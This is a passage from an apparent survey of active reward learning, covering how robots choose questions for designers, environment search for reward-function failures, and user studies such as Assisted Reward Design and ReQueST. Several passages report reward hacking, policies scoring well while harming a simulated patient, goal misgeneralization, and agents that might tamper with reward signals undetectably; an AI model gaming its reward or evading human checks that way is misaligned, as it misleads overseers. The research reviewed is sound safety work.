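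This has caused problems in practice. *Volume removal*, a popular way of choosing questions for robots to ask, picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most probability in the posterior. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score. They conclude that the method had worked only because the search tends to settle on a suboptimal question. In simulations and user studies with robots, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal.

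In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) built a grid with a jail cell that the agent can't leave. All actions there have the same effect, so the expert's choice among them is as unpredictable as possible. A method that queried the expert where its actions were least predictable chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain learned the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid.

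Noise in Alice's choices also makes D less informative than B. Suppose she chooses between routes under the same exponential error model as before, with $\beta = 1$. In D, she almost always picks dirt if lava is worth −10. If lava is worth −2, the routes differ by one point and she picks dirt 73% of the time, and if it is worth −1, she picks dirt 27% of the time. Rob's total uncertainty about her choice is still 0.92 bits, but 0.56 bits of that is noise, so her choice gives him only 0.36 bits of information about lava's value. In B, the routes differ by at least five points whatever lava is worth, so Alice rarely picks the worse one and her choice gives Rob 0.90 bits.

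Even C is now worth 0.06 bits, because Alice would pick the lava by mistake more often if it were only mildly bad. Rob could use that information elsewhere, but not in C.

| Situation | Variance of the grass or lava route | Chance that two plausible rewards disagree | Expected regret of the proxy | Information gain, no errors | Information gain, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
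| B | 64.9 | 0.44 | 3.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| C | 259.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| D | 64.9 | 0.44 | 6.00 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Information gain is the only one of the four scores that needs a model of how Alice answers, and the last two columns show how much the score can depend on that model. In He and Dragan's method, the designer answers with a whole new reward function, and they simplify the calculation by assuming that this function will be the intended one. They report that this worked well in their experiments, though the assumption overestimates the designer.

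### Learning the reward or learning what to do

Information gain about $w$ is a *parameter-focused* criterion because it counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, whether or not the weights affect what Rob does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also uses a parameter-focused criterion when it measures ambiguity by the volume of the set of weights that satisfy every constraint from the designer's feedback. A *decision-focused* criterion counts only uncertainty that could change behaviour or the value of that behaviour.

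Some differences between reward functions never matter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same best policies in every possible task, and argues that any remaining differences between them are "merely representational". Rob can stop learning much sooner if it knows what tasks it will face. For example, whether lava is worth −10 or −2 affects the right choice in B but not in D.

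Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, show how much questioning this can save. They give each reward value an upper and lower bound and assign no probabilities in between. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions within the bounds and $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, the *maximum regret* of a policy is

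$$MR(\pi,\mathcal R) = \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\max_{\pi'}\left[V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\right]$$

and the *minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves. For the proxy's routes in A to D, the maximum regret is 2, 11, 0 and 17. The unlikely candidate in A counts as fully as if it were certain, which is the price of doing without probabilities.

Regan and Boutilier's simulated user answered questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?". One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds, halving that gap. The other weighted each gap by how often the state and action came up, either under the minimax-regret policy or under the rival policy against which its regret was greatest. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the first strategy reduced the total width of the bounds to 15.6% of its original value. The weighted strategy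 left 67.8%, but its questions were more useful for choosing a policy, bringing maximum regret down to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average.

The weighted strategy found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, so about half of the questions went to proving that the policy was good. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, it needed questions about only 12% of the state–action pairs to bring regret almost to zero. All the answers were error-free, and the researchers leave noisy answers to future work.

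With probabilities available, the usual decision-focused measure is the *expected value of information*, the amount by which an answer should improve the best policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{w\mid q}\left[V_w(\pi)\right]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_w\left[V_w(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose Rob will face B and D once each and plans for the average reward. If it asks nothing, its expected loss is 3.67 points in B and 0.33 in D, or 4.0 in total. An error-free answer about B removes the loss in B and leaves the 0.33 in D. An answer about D removes the loss in D and lowers the expected loss in B to 1.67. Both answers provide 0.92 bits of information, but asking about B reduces the total expected loss by 3.67 points, compared with 2.33 for asking about D.

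The situation with the highest regret is therefore not always the best one to ask about. Bajgar and colleagues give a case with two junctions in a row. One turn at the first junction is worth +2 and the other −2, while the turns at the second are worth +10 and −10. Rob knows these values but not which turn has which. The possible loss is greatest from the first junction because it includes any loss at the second, so a method that looks for the largest plausible loss can ask there. If Rob is equally likely to start at either junction and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, asking about the first lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second lowers it to 1.

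Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their method draws reward functions from the posterior, finds a good policy for each, and picks the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in value is most uncertain. It then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference:

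$$q^* = \arg\max_q\, I\left(V_w(\pi_1) - V_w(\pi_2);\, q\right)$$

The comparison includes only policies that are optimal under some plausible reward, so it would leave out C's lava route. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food and has two sensible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. They considered choosing questions to identify the best policy instead, but that would be intractable in general and would waste questions on distinguishing policies that are about equally good.

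They tested the method on simulated robots that had to stop at a goal in a corridor. After 20 questions, the estimated regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot and 2.2 for a four-legged one, compared with 13.3 and 17.2 when questions were chosen by information gain about the reward. Choosing questions at random did slightly better than information gain, at 11.8 and 15. The reward the method learned was not necessarily more accurate overall. The method's advantage was small in a driving task, and it did worse than random questions on some standard locomotion tasks. It took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods.

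A method that learns only what one environment requires may leave a robot poorly prepared for the next, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a good deal for finding edge cases, since Alice's trouble began in a place she had not foreseen. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the learned reward is for. The designer supplies a function $f$ that measures how well two rewards agree, for instance on the ranking of a set of trajectories, and the method asks the question with the highest

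$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\left[f(R_w,R_{w'})\right]$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the posterior we would have after the answer. One of them stands in for the intended reward, which nobody knows. Ordinary information gain is the special case where $f$ is the log posterior probability of $w$.

With simulated users, this approach beat ordinary information gain when the reward had to transfer from one robot arm to another, or from comments on a veterinary forum to comments on a philosophy forum. But the ranking measure needs trajectories representative of the place where the robot will work, and a designer who has those has already solved part of the problem.

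The choice of criterion seems to matter more when more of the world is irrelevant. The method in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) asks the user to choose between the best paths under two plausible rewards, selected so that each path does badly under the other reward. In simulations, it learned faster than an entropy-based method. On a grid with only two starting points, Bajgar and colleagues found that a regret-focused method clearly outperformed information gain about the reward, provided that it weighted each state by how often the agent would visit it. Without the weighting, the two performed about equally well. When the agent could start anywhere, the two kinds of criterion performed similarly.

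### When high expected regret means a real loss

A proxy's expected regret in a situation may not be close to its regret under the intended reward. In D, 5.67 of the 6.0 points of expected regret come from the possibility that lava is worth −10. If Alice's intended value is −2, she loses one point, and if it is −1, she loses nothing. An expected regret of 6.0 guarantees only that some plausible reward makes the loss at least that large.

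If the prior and the model of the designer are right, the averages should be accurate over many designers and situations. But the training environment provided no information about lava, so the score there depends entirely on the prior. If the prior had given −10 a probability of 5% and split the rest evenly between −2 and −1, the expected regret in D would have been 1.3. A high score is a good reason to check with Alice, but it isn't yet evidence that her reward function is wrong.

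He and Dragan could test whether environments with high information gain also had high regret because they used simulated designers, whose intended reward they had chosen themselves. For each environment their method proposed, they divided the regret by the average regret across the environments where the car would later drive. This ratio was higher in environments with high information gain than in random ones or ones that merely looked difficult, even though the method was not searching for regret.

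A low score gives a firmer guarantee, because if the intended reward has posterior probability $p$, its regret is at most the expected regret divided by $p$. In A, this bound is 0.24/0.12, or 2 points, for the less likely grass value. The guarantee weakens as $p$ shrinks, and it disappears for a reward that the prior left out. For example, if Alice valued lava at +1 a cell, Rob would lose 6 points by taking the dirt in C, even though the expected regret there is zero.

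A posterior can also concentrate on the wrong rewards even when it includes the right one. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, using simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup or a utensil but neglected one or two features that mattered, such as distance from a bystander. The standard method inferred a reward from the demonstrations and then chose questions by information gain, so it used its early questions to correct what it had wrongly inferred. Resetting the posterior to complete uncertainty about the neglected features, and assuming that features irrelevant to the task had weights near zero, raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions. This also did better than keeping the misleading posterior and choosing questions to learn about the neglected features.

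## Searching for situations where the written reward fails

Alice could compare situations A to D because somebody had listed them. An engineer usually faces far more possible situations than anyone could list, and discovers that a reward function fails in one of them when the failure occurs. She then fixes the reward and tests again, repeating the process when another failure appears. Assisted Reward Design, a method by He and Dragan, is designed to find these failures earlier. It searches a large collection of environments for the ones where the designer's response would be most informative, and shows them to her while she is still writing the reward function.

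### One round of the search

The designer starts with a reward function that works in an initial environment. The program represents the posterior with sampled reward functions, which He and Dragan call *particles*. When the designer provides a proxy reward, the program weights each particle using the designer model from inverse reward design. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so plausible candidates multiply and implausible ones mostly disappear.

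Next, the program draws candidate environments at random, scores each by information gain, and shows the designer the one with the highest score. She watches the behavior her current reward function produces there, then revises the function before the next round.

Suppose the four candidates are A to D. With $\beta = 1$, B has the highest information gain, so Alice watches Rob cross two cells of lava to avoid nine cells of dirt. If her intended value for lava is −10, she has to lower the proxy's lava weight from −1 to below −4.5 to make Rob take the dirt route. This also fixes D, where any weight below −1.5 is enough. If she had seen D first, where the proxy's expected regret is higher, she might have settled on −2, and Rob would still cross the lava in B.

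The designer can revise in either of two modes. In *independent* mode, her new reward function only has to work in the new environment, as in the divide-and-conquer method. In *joint* mode, it has to work in all the environments so far, and its likelihood adds up the intended reward across them:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M_1,\dots,M_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top\tilde\phi_i\right)$$

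Joint mode is closer to how engineers normally work, but the update treats every revision as independent evidence. Suppose Alice writes a joint reward for A and B without changing the grass weight. If the list of possible proxies includes one for every combination of routes, the posterior probability that grass is worth −3 rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although she has only repeated her earlier weight.

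The shortcut is to assume that the designer answers with the intended reward, so the program takes each particle in turn as that answer. An environment scores highly if the behaviour that results from one particle would do badly under many others, because answering with that particle would make those others implausible.

In the experiments, the program used 500 particles and 64 candidate environments, so it had to solve 32,000 planning problems per round. Batch planning on a small cloud machine took four minutes. Planning one trajectory at a time, at 2.57 per second, would have taken about three and a half hours. He and Dragan look only one round ahead, though a sequence of environments chosen together could be more informative.

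### Results with a simulated designer

In the driving simulation, the car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road. Each environment is a set of starting positions for the cars and cones. There were about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment, where the other cars started in a narrower band around the autonomous car.

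He and Dragan compared their method, which chooses environments by information gain, with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, measured by the sum of inverse distances to the cars and cones. They ran each method from six starting environments. In both modes, planning with the posterior average led to less regret in deployment with their method than with either alternative. It also did better than using the designer's latest proxy directly.

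The simulated designer was much less reliable than the program assumed, with a $\beta$ of at most 0.1 where the inference used 1. The method worked in this problem despite that error, though He and Dragan tried only one set of intended weights.

The comparison with average deployment regret showed that the method tended to propose edge cases, even though it did not search for failures directly. When plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, at least one of them must be wrong, and the current proxy often is. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a situation that an engineer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped.

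### Fourteen robotics experts

Regret can't be calculated for real designers because their intended reward is unknown. He and Dragan recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, gave them ten minutes to get used to the features, and asked them to design rewards for the driving they preferred. They counted 36 reward designs, from four rounds with each of the three methods and three random seeds.

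Seven automatic tests replaced regret as the measure of performance. They counted how often the car drove too fast, drove too slowly or backwards, steered or accelerated too hard, hit another car, hit an obstacle, left the road, or entered the wrong lane. Rewards that experts designed with the help of information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each environment they saw, and according to these ratings, information gain was better at finding edge cases than the difficulty formula. The formula kept selecting similar crowded roads, which earlier revisions had probably already dealt with.

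In some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car passed all seven tests. In three of the published examples, it narrowly avoids a collision. Tailgating would also pass. He and Dragan conclude that a search for violations would miss such cases. That seems right for these examples, but they chose the examples for their high ratings and did not run a search for violations as a comparison, so the study doesn't show how much such a search would miss overall.

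The study is also small and uses a very simple simulator, where the other cars move at constant speed and never react. The method is not guaranteed to find an edge case, even when one exists.

### Where the environments come from

Each round examined 64 of 274,000 environments. If the reward fails in only one environment in 10,000, a random sample of 64 has a 0.6% chance of including such a case, and nine rounds together have about a 6% chance. Improving how the program scores environments wouldn't help, because it scores only the ones it samples.

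*CRED* (Tung, Kumar et al., 2026) replaces the random draw with a search. It first samples several dissimilar reward functions from the posterior and, for each, plans the trajectory the robot would take if that function were right. It then finds the pair of trajectories for which the user's preference would be most informative. An outer loop changes the environment to make the best available pair more informative. This loop uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the environments tried so far and then tries one whose predicted score is high or very uncertain.

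The user compares two trajectories instead of writing a reward function, so there is no written proxy to debug. But the search problem is the same as He and Dragan's, and Tung and colleagues tested directly whether guiding the search helps. Using ten simulated users, they compared their method with a version given the same number of randomly chosen environments. The guided search learned more accurate rewards in all three test domains: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through city streets. In the delivery task, though, randomly generated trajectories in random environments were competitive with it. These trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so they were more varied, but a user study suggested that they were harder for people to judge.

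In that study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the streets, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The difference for the table was not statistically significant. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, the researchers told participants what to want, which was to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study also had no condition that combined the method's own trajectories with random environments, so the evidence for the guided search comes from the simulations.

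An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reported better generalisation to new environments in a grid world and on street maps. The amount of computation remains a limitation, because the newer version still runs an inner search over trajectories for every environment the outer search tries.

Both methods can vary only the parts of an environment that someone has made adjustable, so neither will add lava to Alice's simulator if it has none. Tung and colleagues' search could change the wind during the landing, the positions of objects on the table and the surfaces of streets. The search by He and Dragan could move two cars and two cones.

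One can also choose environments by expected loss instead of information gain. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the environment where even the best policy under the current posterior has high expected regret:

$$\max_{M}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{\pi'}V_{w,M}(\pi') - V_{w,M}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $V_{w,M}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$ under weights $w$. Among Alice's four situations, this rule also picks B, because planning for the average reward already removes most of the expected loss in D. If the maximum is zero, planning for the posterior's average reward is optimal in every environment in the set, for every reward that is possible under the posterior. He and Dragan's method has no comparable stopping rule.

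In Kleine Buening and colleagues' illustration, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always walks to the same goal, and no number of demonstrations will reveal the other two. The method changed the maze between demonstrations and located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

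A designer may not have a simulator. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) let the program learn one from recorded behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, uses this simulator to generate hypothetical trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks all learn to predict these labels from the same data but different random starting points, and the average of their predictions serves as the reward. The networks' disagreement about a trajectory approximates the uncertainty under a reward posterior and takes little compute to calculate.

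Disagreement is only one of four reasons for asking about a trajectory. ReQueST also generates trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking, and ones with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger. The fourth kind is as different as possible from the trajectories that the user has already labelled. In each case the program maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda\log p(\tau)$$

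where $J$ is one of the four scores for trajectory $\tau$, and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned simulator. A high $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories realistic, and a low one lets the program propose behaviour that could never happen.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in three domains. In one, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Methods that collected feedback only on trajectories from the training environment never detected the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

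The setup of the comparison rather favoured ReQueST, because the researchers deliberately put the trap where the other methods would rarely go, while ReQueST could query any point on the map. Querying random points also worked, though it took more queries. So a good part of ReQueST's advantage came from being able to leave the training environment, and less of it from choosing the points carefully.

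In the second domain, recognising handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test contained only 0 to 4. ReQueST generated useful images of the missing digits, but its generator had been trained on all ten. The experiment therefore tested only whether ReQueST would make use of situations its generator could already produce, as if Alice's simulator already contained lava.

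The third domain was a car-racing game with images as input and the same environment for training and testing. ReQueST outperformed the alternatives there too, mainly because the alternatives rarely showed the user unsafe driving.

Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of question in turn to measure what it contributed. Without the disagreement questions, performance fell on the digits and on the map, but in the racing game the lowest-reward questions mattered most. The researchers suggest that disagreement is useful where a program can estimate its uncertainty accurately. The best setting for realism also differed by task. Impossible moves were essential on the map because they allowed questions about the trap itself. In the racing game, the method did best when it showed only driving that was possible under the learned simulator. When the researchers tested the digit and map agents in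 their training environments, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching blocks that controlled its reward signal. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator and ten hours rating short videos by drawing curves. In the cliff version, the method had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell at least 900 times before learning not to. All the remaining falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. However, the ordinary agent collected all three apples, while the safer one averaged two.

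This shows that people can judge hypothetical videos well enough to train an agent, but it doesn't test using disagreement, because Rahtz and colleagues generated only random trajectories and ones with the highest or lowest predicted reward. Their method also relies on people recognising danger, which the researchers expect to become harder if future systems interfere with their rewards in ways that people can't detect.

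### Searching with a fixed definition of failure

Engineers more commonly decide in advance what counts as a failure and search for that. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a given failure, such as a near mid-air collision between aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. Another approach trains a network to predict which starting conditions will lead to failure, and tests those first. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), this found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing in two sets of experiments.

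Searching for a known kind of failure, such as a collision, doesn't require a distribution over rewards, and a collision is a failure under almost any plausible reward. It makes sense to use such a test where one exists, but the search will find whatever the test describes, whether or not it is informative. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. It reduces both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search. A score based on regret avoids the first problem, since an unavoidable crash involves no regret. It also reduces the second, because the posterior changes once the designer corrects a mistake, which makes the same mistake less informative and lowers its score.

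The test can also be wrong in the same way as a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model does the designer's job by writing several reward functions, training a policy on each, looking at the results and revising the best one. No stage of this loop involves searching for new environments. Some of the systems use the benchmark's own score as a predefined test to choose between candidates. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies reached at least 75% of the full score, but two of the paper's authors, acting as raters, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. On another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Because these policies scored well, a search for low scores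 would not have flagged any of them.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a regret-based search with a reliable reward. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that had learned to go to the corner would do almost as well in training as one that had learned to go to the cheese. With ordinary training, mice tended to learn the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When an adversary selected mazes where the mouse had high regret, 1% was enough to teach the right goal. If no mazes had the cheese elsewhere to begin with, the search could still succeed, but only if the adversary could move the cheese.

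In this case the written reward was correct, but the mouse had learned a different goal from it. The adversary could find the informative mazes because it was using the correct goal, which was to reach the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases, and suggest that future work treat the goal as uncertain there. This would combine the two kinds of search, because the adversary would compute regret under a posterior over reward functions instead of under a single reward assumed to be true.

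Researchers are also beginning to use disagreement to find flaws in the specifications of language models, without computing a reward posterior. For programs that check a model's answers and reward the correct ones, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker on many generated answers before training begins, and inspecting those on which strict and lenient versions of the checker disagree.

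Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, took a similar approach to the written guidelines that companies use to train their models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and protecting the user's business, and measured how differently twelve models responded. All five of the OpenAI models broke the company's published guidelines in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed. Many of these cases came from principles that contradict each other or allow several readings.

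The models took the place of the particles here, but they were not samples from a posterior. They differ in size and training as well as in how they interpret the guidelines, so some of their disagreement does not come from ambiguity. The judges of compliance were also language models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced much of that disagreement to the wording of the guidelines too.

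## Asking the designer about what remains ambiguous

A search can find a situation where the plausible rewards disagree, but only the designer can say which is right. In He and Dragan's method, the designer writes a whole new reward function, which takes a lot of work and partly repeats what she has already said. In other methods, she answers shorter questions. Short answers are easier to give but reveal less, so the choice of question and the way the program interprets her answer matter a good deal.

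### Choosing between second-best options

Mindermann and colleagues call their method active inverse reward design, and illustrate it with a program that buys flights for a designer, also called Alice. She wants a cheap flight, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her first reward function counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best on the list. She considers the job done, but she has never mentioned red-eyes, so the program buys a cheap red-eye when it is given a new list.

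Her final reward function shows only that the nonstop flight is the best of the first list. She would have been just as happy with that flight if she didn't mind flying overnight. To find out whether she minds, the program offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she dislikes the overnight leg as much as paying an extra $3, so she picks the reward function that leads to the $8 flight. If the two flights are otherwise alike, the program has learned that she would pay at least $2 to avoid a red-eye.

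This works because the program restricts her choice. A designer who can pick from every reward function will always pick one that leads to the best behaviour, so asking her again produces the same answer. Suppose ten reward functions lead to ten different flights. If she never makes mistakes, one choice from the full list has ten possible outcomes, or 3.3 bits of information. Choices between pairs can eventually establish her whole ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible orderings, or 21.8 bits.

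Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question. In a *discrete query*, the designer picks the best of a few reward functions after looking at the behaviour each one produces. In a *feature query*, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the others, for example by moving sliders and watching the chosen flight change. The fixed weights don't have to be plausible, because the program chooses them only to make her settings informative.

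The program selects its questions by information gain. It can't check every discrete query, since a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five. Instead, it builds the set one reward function at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain most, which takes at most 500 evaluations. In tests, this worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random queries.

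In each experiment, a simulated designer answered 20 queries about either the choice among 100 flights or the ten-by-ten grid. The grid contained 20 objects, and a robot had to stay near the "hot" ones and away from the "cold" ones. After each answer, the researchers planned with the average of the posterior in 100 new environments and measured the regret.

The first experiment compared small, randomly chosen queries with repeated use of the full method. The full method had lower regret after the first query because it had already identified the best behaviour. Repeating it then added little information, and the small queries overtook it after about five queries. In a further experiment, queries selected by information gain did much better than random ones, especially later, when a random query was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained.

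Larger discrete queries lowered the total regret over the 20 answers, but the simulation assumed that the designer chose as accurately from a long list as from a short one, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. Feature queries did well even when the designer set only one weight at a time. The researchers did no user study, so their results show how informative such answers could be if people gave them reliably.

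The method wouldn't have helped with the lava, because Rob's training yard has none and somebody would first have to change the yard. Red-eyes, by contrast, were already on the first list of flights, so the program only had to make Alice compare them with something.

### What a wrong answer does to the posterior

Each answer updates the posterior through Bayes' rule, usually with the same exponential error model as before. That model gives every answer a nonzero probability under every candidate reward, so a wrong answer makes the intended reward less probable without ruling it out.

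But it can come close. In situation B, Rob can cross two cells of lava or nine of dirt. Suppose lava is worth −10, so Alice prefers the dirt by 11 points, but she clicks on the wrong picture. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives such a mistake a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Rob's probability that lava is worth −10 falls from one third to about 1 in 120,000. If Rob repeats the question and Alice answers correctly, the probability rises to 0.2%, then to 27% after a second correct answer and 98% after a third.

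People misread questions or press the wrong button about as often when the stakes are high as when they are low. If the model instead assumed that Alice answers wrongly 5% of the time whatever the stakes, one mistake would lower the probability to 2.6%, and one correct answer would bring it back to a third. That model has the opposite weakness, since it assumes she is just as reliable when two routes are nearly equal.

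What a question asks and how it is worded can prevent some mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out the most candidates, but nobody could see the difference. Choosing questions by information gain avoids such near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal", so that someone with no preference doesn't have to invent one.

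Occasional mistakes tend to average out over many answers if the error model is roughly right. Correcting for a person who keeps overlooking the same thing is harder, because more of their answers make the posterior worse.

### Telling indifference from inattention

Suppose a person guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Either they don't care about the laptop or they care and weren't paying attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving every feature its own attention level $\beta_i$ in place of a single $\beta$ for the whole reward:

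$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

Attention $\beta_i$ and weight $w_i$ appear only as a product, so no number of demonstrations of this kind can separate them. If $\beta_i$ is zero, then whatever $w_i$ is, the demonstrations look the same as if $w_i$ were zero and the person were paying full attention.

An ordinary posterior is computed as if the person paid equal attention to everything, so it counts inattention as evidence that they don't care. In a simple version, the cup passes either near the laptop or far from it, and the person either doesn't care or prefers "far" by 2 points. With $\beta = 1$, an attentive person who cares would choose "far" 88% of the time. Someone who cares but isn't paying attention does so in five demonstrations out of ten. That result is about 77 times likelier if the person doesn't care, so from an even prior,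 the posterior probability of this wrong answer rises to 98.7%. After twenty demonstrations with the same split, the odds in its favor are nearly 6,000 to one. The weight on lava, by contrast, stayed at its prior, so a method that looks for uncertainty could find it.

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features in the demonstrations. A feature should vary more from one demonstration to the next if the person neglects it than if they control it carefully. Normal variance differs between features, so the researchers simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it, and record the variance in both cases. They then calculate which set of neglected features best explains the variances in the real demonstrations. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider relevant, such as the distance to an apple.

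High variance can still mean either indifference or inattention, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns about the neglected feature only from the new demonstrations, and about everything else only from the first ones. But unless the language model has already removed the feature, the robot will ask a person who really is indifferent to demonstrate a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

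In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, asking about the detected features generally led to better rewards than asking about random ones, and came close to the results of perfect detection. But the simulated people either controlled a feature closely or ignored it completely, like the ones the researchers had used to calibrate the detector, while real people's attention is probably more uneven.

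The researchers also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for them, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test trajectories. The average change was −0.018 when the robot only asked, −0.016 when it showed its behaviour and +0.021 when it named the feature.

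These changes are small, and they depend on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it treated every demonstration as equally informative about all features, the result for the named-feature condition was −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the special interpretation to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. That interpretation was justified in the named-feature condition because the robot had told people what to focus on. In the other conditions it would have been a guess, and people who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem.

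The request was also ambiguous. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it how to work at a safe distance and went closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. People also paid less attention to the features the robot hadn't named. They didn't find the task easier with an explanation. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the display of the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

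### Asking for comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time may struggle again, so in their second paper, Merker and colleagues have the robot generate pairs of trajectories and ask the person which is better. The robot first repairs the posterior as described earlier, resetting the weights on neglected features and moving those on irrelevant features close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then automatically leads to comparisons that involve the neglected features.

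The 13.0% gain over standard active learning after five questions was an average over 20 simulated cases, covering both tasks and every choice of one or two neglected features. After ten questions the average gain was 11.3%. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated person had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. Much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected features, since a version that corrected only the irrelevant features gained less.

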